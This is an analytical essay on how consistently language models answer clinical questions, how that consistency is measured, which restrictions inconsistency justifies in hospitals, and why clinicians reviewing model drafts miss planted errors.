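Suzuki got identical output in all 700 runs of an open model on a dedicated machine over two days. To do the same, a hospital must use a model that its developer has published for download, and not all of those work. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, could not run in batch-invariant mode. Repeatability also doesn't ensure that the answers are right, since the system can give the same wrong answer every time.

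### Two models with the same score

Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that two models both score 80% on a test. Model A is always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest, so two runs on the same case always agree. Model B has an 80% chance of being right on each case, so two runs agree only when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which happens 68% of the time. With more than two possible answers, two wrong runs of B might name different diseases, and the rate of agreement would fall towards 64%.

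If the final answer is the majority of five independent runs, B is right about 94% of the time, which is the probability that at least three runs are right (0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328). A is still right on 80% of cases, because all five runs make the same mistake on the rest. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gets a hard case right in only 40% of runs, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

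A hospital might try to make model B consistent by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. B would then repeat its first answer whenever a case was rerun. It would look as consistent as A but still be wrong on about 20% of cases, and rerunning a case would no longer reveal any of these errors. The next section examines how disagreement between runs can serve as a warning, which is possible only when the runs can differ.

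Real models fall somewhere between A and B, and Cohen's kappa roughly measures where. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement on whether an answer is right is 68% for both A and B, so A has a kappa of 1 and B a kappa of 0. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares two runs of Doctorina, a diagnostic system for primary care, on 150 cases. In 128 of them (85.3%), the system's top diagnosis either matched the reference in both runs or missed it in both. Kappa was 0.517, about halfway between B and A. Many of this system's errors would therefore recur on a second run, but many would not.

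A model can give the same answer to a question every time and still be wrong. D'Amario and colleagues ran the better models in their study ten times on each question at a temperature of 0.3. HuatuoGPT-o1 chose the same option all ten times on 25 questions, and 11 of those answers were wrong. Diabetica-7B did so on 29 questions and was wrong on 16, more than half.

### Scores for repeatability and reproducibility

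Agreement is easy to count when the answers are yes or no. For free text, Shyr and colleagues propose four scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most consistent. Two of them compare meaning, using a separate program that converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings of similar answers point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. The other two scores use the model's probabilities for each token.

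- *Semantic repeatability* is (c + 1) ÷ 2, where *c* is the average cosine over all pairs of runs. If three runs have pairwise cosines of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.79, the average is 0.85 and the score is 0.925.
- *Semantic reproducibility* applies the same formula to different prompts. It first averages the embeddings of all the runs under each prompt, then compares these averages in pairs.
- *Internal repeatability* is 1 − H ÷ log₂k. *H* is the average entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, taken over the *k* most likely tokens at each position and then over all positions and runs. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 when two are equally likely.
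- *Internal reproducibility* is 1 − D ÷ log₂k, where *D* is the average difference in entropy between pairs of prompts, ignoring its sign.

Shyr and colleagues computed these scores for 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 rare-disease cases. They tested three models with five prompts, each asking for a different style of reasoning, and ran every combination 100 times on each question and case, producing 912,000 answers. Scores varied less from prompt to prompt on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. One possible reason they give is that the models had probably seen the public exam questions in training but not the private cases.

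Consistency could be compared with accuracy only for GPT-4 on the exam questions. Under four of the five prompts, its repeatability did not differ significantly between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, correct diagnoses were associated with higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility had no significant link with accuracy. The meaning of the answers varied least across prompts for Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, which is another reason not to treat stability as a sign of quality. All three models are now old.

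All four scores can also stay high while the diagnosis changes, which makes them weak for judging diagnoses. In the three-run example above, the third run could have named a different disease and the semantic score would still be 0.925. In the internal scores, a crucial word counts for little among many trivial ones. If the model is certain of every token in a 100-token answer except the diagnosis, where it is split evenly between two diseases, the average entropy is 0.01. With the study's *k* of 30, internal repeatability is then 0.998. Internal reproducibility would be perfect even if two prompts led the model to opposite diagnoses, as long as it was equally certain each time.

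For medical use, a more informative measure is how often the diagnoses or orders extracted from two runs match. Studies report this agreement in different ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. Model B's answers match in 68% of pairs, but all five runs give the same answer only 33% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement between pairs, because the share of cases with at least one difference can only rise as researchers add runs.

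### How much answers vary in practice

Much of the variation in free text is harmless rewording. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) asked four small open models and one small OpenAI model 100 consumer health questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76% to 99% of the answers were uniquely worded. But the average similarity in meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1, so Buskila attributes most of the variation to paraphrase. Buskila also warns that even poor matches can score high on this scale. The models' answers scored about 0.85 for similarity to the reference answers, even though a language model acting as judge rated some models' answers below 0.5 out of 1 for correctness and safety. A similarity of 0.95 between two runs is therefore weak evidence that they give a patient the same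 advice.

Average scores can be stable while individual answers change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about hospital patients, such as which diagnoses an admission will lead to. The standard deviation of the overall score across runs was at most 0.4 points. But on one set of questions, only about 71% to 75% got identical answers in all five runs. The gains and losses on individual patients cancelled out in the total.

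The clearest examples of models changing their recommendations come from questions on which doctors disagree. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) asked six models four yes-or-no questions about hospital patients, five times each. In half of the 24 combinations of model and question, the model changed its recommendation at least once, and in six it split three to two. One question was whether a woman with an irregular heartbeat and a newly treated bleeding ulcer should restart her anticoagulant before going home. Restarting it risks another bleed, but waiting risks a stroke. OpenAI's o1 and Grok 3 each recommended waiting in three runs and restarting in two.

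Landon and colleagues chose questions with no single correct answer, so a changed recommendation was not necessarily an error. Consistent recommendations could also be unsound. OpenEvidence, a system trained on biomedical literature, never changed its recommendation on any question, but it was the only one that did not mention the woman's risk of stroke. In all five runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against sending another patient home, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

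Landon and colleagues queried these models in March and April 2025. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues tested mostly newer ones in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026). They gave each model 60 short ethical dilemmas, three times each, and requested temperature 0. GPT-5 gave the same yes-or-no answer in all three runs on 57 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54 and DeepSeek-R1 on 51. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on all 59 cases it answered. Agreement was higher than in Landon's study, but the questions were different and there were fewer runs, so the comparison can't show that newer models are more repeatable.

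When a model acts as an agent and places orders itself, differences between runs can affect a patient's care more directly. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two small open models carry out 50 tasks in a simulated medical records system, such as ordering a test or a referral. Each model did every task five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in all, and the researchers compared the resulting orders. The figures in the table are numbers of tasks.

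| | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placed an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing from some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Some of the differences were technical. The same order would have gone through if sent to one address in the records system but failed if sent to another. But in the last column, the model changed what it ordered on 28 of 43 tasks, including the drug on five and the dose on three. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the orders differed but the benchmark's pass-or-fail grade stayed the same.

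These rates can't be generalized to stronger systems, because the agents completed only 18% to 31% of runs successfully. No model succeeded on every run of a task while changing what it ordered between runs. The experiment shows that weak agents fail in different ways on different runs, but it does not show whether a capable agent also succeeds in different ways.

Suzuki's study has the most current models, but it tested them on documents about medical devices rather than on patients. Each of the 14 deployments received 70 requests five times on each of two days, with character-for-character identical text each time. A request asked whether a device's documents satisfied a regulatory requirement, and the model had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine", with quotations as evidence. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their conclusion on at least one request. Within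 a single day, GPT-6 Astra changed its conclusion on six requests through OpenAI and ten through Azure, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11 and ten through its two services. For those two models, two runs of the same request had a 5% to 8% chance of reaching different conclusions. Because each request ran only five times a day, the test could have missed some instability even in deployments that showed no changes.

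Through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 cited different passages between runs on 23 of the 70 requests and changed its conclusion on 11. For one glucose meter, it found the requirement satisfied in one run and not satisfied in another, and in the other three it answered that it could not tell. The two runs that reached a conclusion quoted different studies from the same document. A reviewer who checked the quotations behind the first answer would have found support for it, and a reviewer who checked those behind the second might have too.

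## When inconsistent answers justify a restriction

A hospital tests a model on one set of cases and then uses it on other patients. The argument from reproducibility holds that inconsistent answers break the link between the two:

1. A test tells a hospital about a later answer only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test.
2. Language models answer differently from run to run, from one wording to another and from version to version.
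3. A good test result therefore does not certify any individual answer.
4. So a clinician must check every answer.

The third statement is true, but it would also be true of a perfectly consistent model, because an accuracy score never shows which answers are wrong. A test can establish an error rate, and inconsistency matters if it stops that rate from applying to later patients. The third statement also doesn't fully support the fourth, which assumes that the clinician's check works and that nothing less burdensome would be enough.

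### Much of the variation is only in wording

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* defines consistency in a way that suits medicine. Reviewers compared two answers to the same question and counted differences in wording or detail only if they changed the interpretation or what the patient would probably do. Most of the rewording that Buskila observed would not count by that standard, although Buskila warns that it can still change what a reader understands and make an audit harder.

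The same conclusion can also rest on different evidence. In 12 of the 14 deployments that Suzuki tested, the quoted passages changed more often between requests than the conclusion did, so a reviewer may have to check different sources each time.

The objection also doesn't cover changes in the patient's wording. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite clinical cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more hesitant. Physicians and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed an in-person visit, or needed a test or referral. On cases where the rewriting didn't change the physicians' majority decision, the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 percentage points, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

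This comparison favours the physicians, since it keeps only the cases on which their majority decision did not change and scores everyone against that decision. But it shows that the decisions of the five models, all old by now, changed with the phrasing, and that accuracy on the original text did not predict how much they changed. Across all cases, GPT-4o started with the highest accuracy (91.7%) and lost ten points when the tone became more colourful, while MedGemma started with the lowest accuracy and never lost more than 3.6 points.

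### Physicians disagree too

Showing a doctor the same case twice is the closest human counterpart to running a model twice. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012) asked eight hospital doctors whether they would diagnose suspected heart failure in 45 short written cases, five of which were repeats. Kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.53 for the consultants' agreement with their own earlier answers and 0.25 for their agreement with one another. The two most junior doctors gave the same answer both times to every repeated case. These figures are rough because the study had only eight doctors and five repeated cases.

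In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), 1,038 doctors in 19 countries read written psychiatric cases and chose diagnoses from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and more experienced doctors did not agree significantly more often. Agreement is higher on some other tasks. In *Feasibility of Asynchronous and Automated Telemedicine in Otolaryngology*, four ear, nose and throat specialists reached a kappa of 0.71 on 20 remote cases.

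Such differences affect whether patients are admitted to hospital. *Physician Variability in Management of Emergency Department Patients with Chest Pain* reports that individual physicians admitted between 54% and 96% of their chest-pain patients. Models can be more consistent than physicians. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), both rated the same options in four scenarios, and the typical standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models' ratings and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians'.

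Variation alone doesn't justify requiring a check on every answer a model gives, because physicians' answers also vary and we don't require a check on each of them. But a hospital with many physicians differs from a hospital with one model, because the physicians' disagreements are spread across patients and a patient can ask for another opinion.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient leave. On 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and a typical model made the same choice at least nine times on 82% of the dilemmas. The models did not vary more on the dilemmas that divided physicians, so a model's consistency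 does not show that physicians agree. If a hospital system used one such model for all its patients, they would all get the same answer to a question on which physicians disagree.

### A known error rate can be enough

Suppose a hospital runs a model once on each of 1,000 randomly chosen cases and finds 30 errors. The true error rate on such cases is probably between 2% and 4%. This holds whether the model always fails on the same cases or fails at random, because the 30 errors already reflect any randomness in its answers. Doctors rely on error rates in the same way when they use a blood test to rule out an embolism.

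The test's estimate no longer applies if, for example, the provider later updates the model or the hospital starts using it on notes written in another style. Run-to-run variation is therefore a weaker reason to restrict a model than sensitivity to wording or version.

An overall rate is also weak evidence of how well a model diagnoses rare diseases. If five of the 1,000 patients had an aortic dissection and the model diagnosed all five, its true failure rate on dissections could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty is a reason to test the model further or to review its chest-pain cases, even if it never changes an answer.

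### Identical answers can be identically wrong

Hospitals can remove much of the variation by fixing the version of everything they run. Suzuki built a system that reads documents, finds the relevant passages and assesses them. He reran it on 337 files after interruptions, in different orders and on a second machine with the same type of processor. All 776 assessments and every intermediate step were identical. Fixing the language model alone would not have been enough, because the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 scanned files when Suzuki turned off the safeguard against rounding differences in the program that reads scanned pages. Suzuki considers such repeatability useful for auditing and controlling changes, but not sufficient to validate a system.

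Consistency is not enough to justify lifting a restriction, because a consistent system repeats its errors too. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort 50 written telephone-triage cases into five levels of urgency, ten times each. The model got 12 cases wrong on all ten runs, so making it deterministic would not correct them.

### Where the argument is strongest

Inconsistency does the most harm when a small change in the answer leads to a different action. Emergency doctors use the HEART score to help decide which chest-pain patients can go home. It adds points for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test. EMOttawa, an emergency medicine blog, summarises a 2021 study of 336 patients in which doctors' and researchers' scores agreed 78% of the time. According to JournalFeed, most differences were one point, and most of those fell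 between 3 and 4, the boundary between going home and staying in hospital. If a model's score for a patient varied between 3 and 4 from run to run, chance would decide whether the patient stayed in hospital. Variation between 7 and 8 would matter much less because both scores are above the boundary.

Triage is a series of such boundaries. In the study by Janiszewski and colleagues, GPT-5.2 assigned 20% of cases different urgency levels on different runs. Letting it search the web raised this to 26%.

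When a model sends orders straight to a patient's record, any variation in those orders takes effect without human review. The weak agents described in the previous section sometimes changed the drug or dose between runs, and a clinician who saw only one run would not have known.

Unannounced model changes can affect every patient at once, and inconsistent answers make them harder to detect. If a model always gave the same answers before an update, a single changed answer afterwards shows that the update had an effect. Suzuki points out that if the answers already varied, the hospital has to run each case repeatedly to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

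The same difficulty arises when investigators reconstruct a case after a patient is harmed. If the patient with the torn aorta dies, an investigator who enters the same notes again may get "aortic dissection" and wrongly conclude that the doctor ignored a correct draft. A saved copy of the original draft prevents that mistake. If the system always gave the same answer to the same notes, the investigator could also add the weak pulse to the notes and see whether it changes the diagnosis.

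### Sending split cases to a clinician

Disagreement between runs can also help a hospital choose which answers to review. The software runs the same question through the model several times and passes the case to a clinician if the answers differ too much. This can catch only errors that vary between runs.

In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) measured how well disagreement among an open model's answers identifies wrong ones. They drew ten answers to each question and scored how widely the answers were spread. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows how much accuracy rose when the models answered only the half of the questions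 with the least disagreement.

| Questions about | AUROC | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Long patient records (LongHealth) | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 0.69 | 10.3 |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| Where emergency patients should go next (MIMIC-IV-ED) | 0.56 | 4.3 |

The method did worst on the task involving emergency patients, which was the closest to the chest-pain case. On that task, the models agreed with themselves 83% of the time when right and 79% when wrong, so disagreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over the ten answers was even less useful, changing accuracy by only 0.15 points. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be used to filter answers but never to certify that one is correct.

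### Certified abstention

Abstention means a model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. *Certified* abstention adds a statistical limit on the error rate among the answers the model does give. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) introduces ProbeGuard, a certified abstention method for a system that draws eight answers to a medical question. If the eight differ, the system looks up evidence and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

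Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On 746 questions from a medical exam dataset, all eight answers matched in the first round, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of unanimous first-round answers were wrong. A model can repeat a falsehood from its training as easily as a fact. On the exam questions, later agreement was even less reliable, and 58% of the answers settled in the fourth round were wrong.

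ProbeGuard therefore checks whether the eight explanations for a unanimous answer support one another. It also searches for evidence against the answer and prompts the model again with that evidence. Across three datasets, the majority answer then changed in 14% to 27% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, but in only 3% to 6% of the cases where it was right. This difference is real, but most of the wrong answers remained unchanged.

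The two checks produce a score, and the certificate comes from choosing a cut-off for it. The hospital first decides on the highest error rate α that it will accept among unreviewed answers, then runs the system on cases with known answers. For each possible cut-off, it counts the *n* cases that score above it and the *E* errors among them, and calculates

p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ E],

the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were α. Suppose α is 15%. Six errors in 100 cases give a *p* of 0.5%, and nine errors give 5.5%. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false certificate and tries five cut-offs, each one needs a *p* of 1% or less, so six errors would pass and nine would not. Among the cut-offs that pass, the hospital takes the one that lets the system answer the most cases.

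With a 15% limit, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous exam questions, or about a third of all questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. With more cases for calibration, it could answer 89% of the unanimous questions.

The certificate describes an average over similar cases and does not cover any particular patient. It also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. When Wang and colleagues pooled the calibration questions from two datasets, no cut-off passed. They tested only small models on multiple-choice questions. An error rate of 15% is also far too high for a decision about anticoagulants. Even with a single cut-off, a hospital would need about 300 answered cases without an error to certify a limit of 1% with 95% confidence. Collecting that many could take years for a disease as rare as aortic dissection.

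### Following a written guideline step by step

Another approach is to leave less of the decision to the model. In October 2026, Janiszewski and colleagues described ALLMTS, a telephone-triage system built on 314 guidelines that nurses already use. GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age, sex and reason for calling from the nurse's note, selects a guideline, and answers each of its yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule then checks the answers from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determines the decision, so anyone can trace the result to one question.

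On 566 written cases, ALLMTS chose the correct level of care 95% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 alone. It sent 2% of callers somewhere too urgent, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2 alone, and 4% somewhere not urgent enough, compared with 10%. The table shows its results over ten runs on the 50 cases described above.

| | ALLMTS | GPT-5.2 given the guideline to read | GPT-5.2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
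| Cases with a different level of urgency on some runs | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Cases right on all ten runs | 47 | 43 | 28 |
| Cases wrong on all ten runs | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Giving the model the right guideline produced most of the improvement, and having it answer the questions one by one added a smaller gain. The approach removed both consistent and random errors, which keeping the same software version could not have done.

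But the cases make the system look better than it is, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each one to test a particular question in the guidelines. On two outside sets of cases, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time, and experts judged that many of those cases lacked details that a nurse would have asked about. The system treats anything missing from the note as absent. If nobody had recorded the weak pulse of the patient with the torn aorta, ALLMTS would answer "no" to a question about it on every run.

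The same division of labour has helped elsewhere. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models extracted risk factors from notes almost perfectly but often assigned the wrong risk category. The best model's agreement with specialists had a weighted kappa of 0.69, against 0.52 for individual clinicians. When the researchers put the extracted values into the published formula, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model on the 20 cases the formula covers. Written rules also make people more consistent. *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* (Henning, Lydersen and Døllner, 2016) found that nurses using a triage algorithm matched the agreed level in 85% of their ratings of written cases, and did about as well nine months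 later.

### Which restriction fits which inconsistency

The appropriate restriction depends on what changes between a model's answers and whether anyone can act on the change in time. The argument from reproducibility therefore does not support one rule for every model and task.

| What varies | Restriction it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the wording of the answer | None, but the hospital should save the text that the clinician saw |
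| The recommended action, with most errors among the split cases | Selective review of split cases |
| The recommended action, with splits about as common among right answers as wrong ones | Full verification |
| The recommended action, when a patient describes the same facts differently | Full verification until tests on reworded cases give an acceptable error rate |
| Answers after an update or a change of service | Version control: fix the version, record it, and retest before accepting a new one |
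| Orders that take effect before anyone can check them | No use for that task |

A hospital needs evidence from its own task to justify selective review, because a method that was informative on long patient records was nearly useless on emergency patients. Version control is always worth having, because without it an error rate measured in March may not describe the system in use in June.

If a model under a fixed version drafts "pulmonary embolism" for the patient with the torn aorta on every run and in every wording, none of these restrictions would catch the error. The case for reviewing that draft depends on the model's error rate and on whether a clinician reading it would notice the missing diagnosis.

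## Why reviewers miss a model's errors

If the notes of the patient with the torn aorta record a weak pulse and the model overlooks it, the clinician reviewing the draft still has enough information to doubt the diagnosis. The third premise behind the draft rule is that this clinician will catch the error. Researchers test this premise by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many people notice. Clinicians in these experiments miss many of the errors, even those whose training warned them that the machine could be wrong.

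### Failing to look and failing to weigh

People show automation complacency when they monitor a machine less closely because they assume it is working correctly. This differs from automation bias, which is a failure to weigh the evidence independently. A complacent reviewer signs the chest-pain draft without opening the notes and never learns about the weak pulse. A biased reviewer may read about the pulse but put it down to a careless measurement, because the draft offers another explanation for the pain. A hospital could tell the two apart only by recording what each reviewer looked at. Requiring reviewers to open the notes would help only with complacency.

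Either failure can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, someone does something harmful because the machine recommended it, such as giving heparin to the patient with the torn aorta. In an error of *omission*, someone fails to do something necessary because the machine didn't prompt it. The same draft can also cause this error in the same patient, because it never mentions dissection and so nobody compares the blood pressure in both arms or orders a scan of the aorta.

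*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that directly measured errors of omission in breast screening. Ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without software that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the software missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the software. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The researchers deliberately included many software errors in the test, so the drop may not be as large in a real clinic.

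### Why rare errors are harder to notice

These ideas come from research on pilots and industrial operators. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But she cited evidence that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator also gets less practice at the task, and then has to perform it in the unusual situations the machine couldn't handle.

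In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later experiments and found that complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention, as a doctor on a busy ward does. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention.

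AHRQ applies the same reasoning to medicine. It warns that when a model rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few it does make. It adds that time pressure and heavy workloads make people rely on automation more. Hospitals often buy these tools to save time, but checking every draft thoroughly uses up much of the time saved.

Reviewers' attention fades as errors become rarer because each check takes the same effort but is less likely to find an error. Suppose a clinician reviews 40 drafts a day. If 17% are wrong, there are about seven errors to find each day, and the clinician soon learns what they look like. If 1% are wrong, there is one error every two or three days, and nearly every careful check confirms that the draft was fine.

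A better model can be safer for patients even if reviewers become worse at checking it. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers correct, falls from 80% to 30%. The number of errors that get past reviewers then falls from 2 to 0.7 per 100 drafts. But the number that reviewers correct falls from 8 to 0.3 per 100 drafts, for about the same work. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how clinicians' catch rates change as a language model improves.

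### A trial with planted errors

The most direct test of whether training protects doctors is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

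The physicians could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, alongside conventional reference materials. Half of them received its recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

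Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the differential diagnosis, the evidence given for and against each condition, and the proposed next steps. A secondary measure was whether each answer's first-choice diagnosis was right.

| | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference, percentage points (95% interval) |
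|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

The physicians who got flawed advice gave a wrong first-choice diagnosis about two and a half times as often as the others. Half of the recommendations they received were sound, so if the averages cover all six cases and each planted error affected only its own case, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large as the table shows.

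Training did not make the physicians in the trial immune to the model's errors, but untrained physicians might have done even worse. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

The study also can't be used to estimate how often physicians catch a model's errors in ordinary practice. Half the cases contained errors, far more than a good model would produce. A physician who spotted one error might have become suspicious of the other cases, which doesn't happen when errors are months apart. But the physicians also knew that a mistake wouldn't harm anyone, and some might have looked harder if the patients had been real.

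### Does it matter that a machine gave the advice?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that its result resembles what happens when doctors get wrong information from any source. A doctor who hears "this is an embolism" from a trusted colleague may also stop looking for other causes. If they are right, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice in general and does not demonstrate a bias specific to advice from machines.

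The trial can't settle this because both of its groups received advice from a model. It lacked two control groups. One would have diagnosed the same cases without advice. Without that group, we can't separate the 14-point gap into the harm done by wrong advice and the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. Suppose unaided physicians would have scored 78%. Then about seven points of the unadjusted gap of nearly 12 would be lost help, and only about five would be harm.

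The second missing group would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, attributed to a human colleague. If its scores fell as far as those of the group that got them from the model, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If physicians were misled more often when they thought a model had written the advice, the difference would be automation bias in the strict sense. Varying the label on correct advice would also be useful, because people who trust models more in general would gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice.

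In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label, as the objection predicts. The radiologists among them rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but this general doubt did not protect them from particular errors.

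The label can make a difference in other conditions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, found that physicians who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. They may use good advice more readily when they think it comes from a machine, but all the advice in that study was correct, so it doesn't show that they also follow a machine's mistakes more readily. Both studies used short advice about images, and a language model's long, confident explanation might be more persuasive.

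Adding a comparison group without advice can change how bad the problem looks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors talked to simulated patients in 260 difficult consultations. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every conversation and produced suggestions, but the doctors could see them in only 140. The suggestions were hidden in the other 120, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its answer.

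When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened anyway, so the 57% figure overstates how often doctors deferred to the assistant. The difference between the two rates, 17 percentage points after adjustment, was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in matching errors to an increase of 37 points. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

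The simulation therefore suggests that reviewers also miss errors because the cases that mislead a model often mislead doctors, whether or not the doctors trust the model.

There is older evidence that wrong advice does add some harm beyond this. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in *Automation bias* (2012). In the medical studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with having no software. That software was much simpler than a language model, and the estimate comes from only a few of the 74 studies.

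The objection by Zwaan and colleagues weakens the claim that machines are uniquely misleading, but it gives less support to the draft rule. If doctors accept wrong advice from colleagues as readily as from software, reviewers will still approve wrong drafts, and hospitals should expect the same problem when one doctor reviews another's diagnosis.

### Which clinicians are misled

Experience helps reviewers catch a model's errors, but studies disagree about how much. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The researchers gave them suggested ratings, which they said came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

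| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Some of those mammograms may have been difficult even without a suggestion.

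*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for senior radiology residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They performed about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones. Among junior residents, misleading estimates nearly halved diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases. This was partly because the juniors lacked skill, since they classified only 44% of the malignant cases correctly even when the estimate was right.

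*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar pattern. Seeing a model's differential diagnosis helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit. The clinicians who benefit most from a model are therefore often the least able to check it. This is a problem for hospitals that want to use models where specialists are scarce, because the reviewer there will usually be a generalist or a junior doctor.

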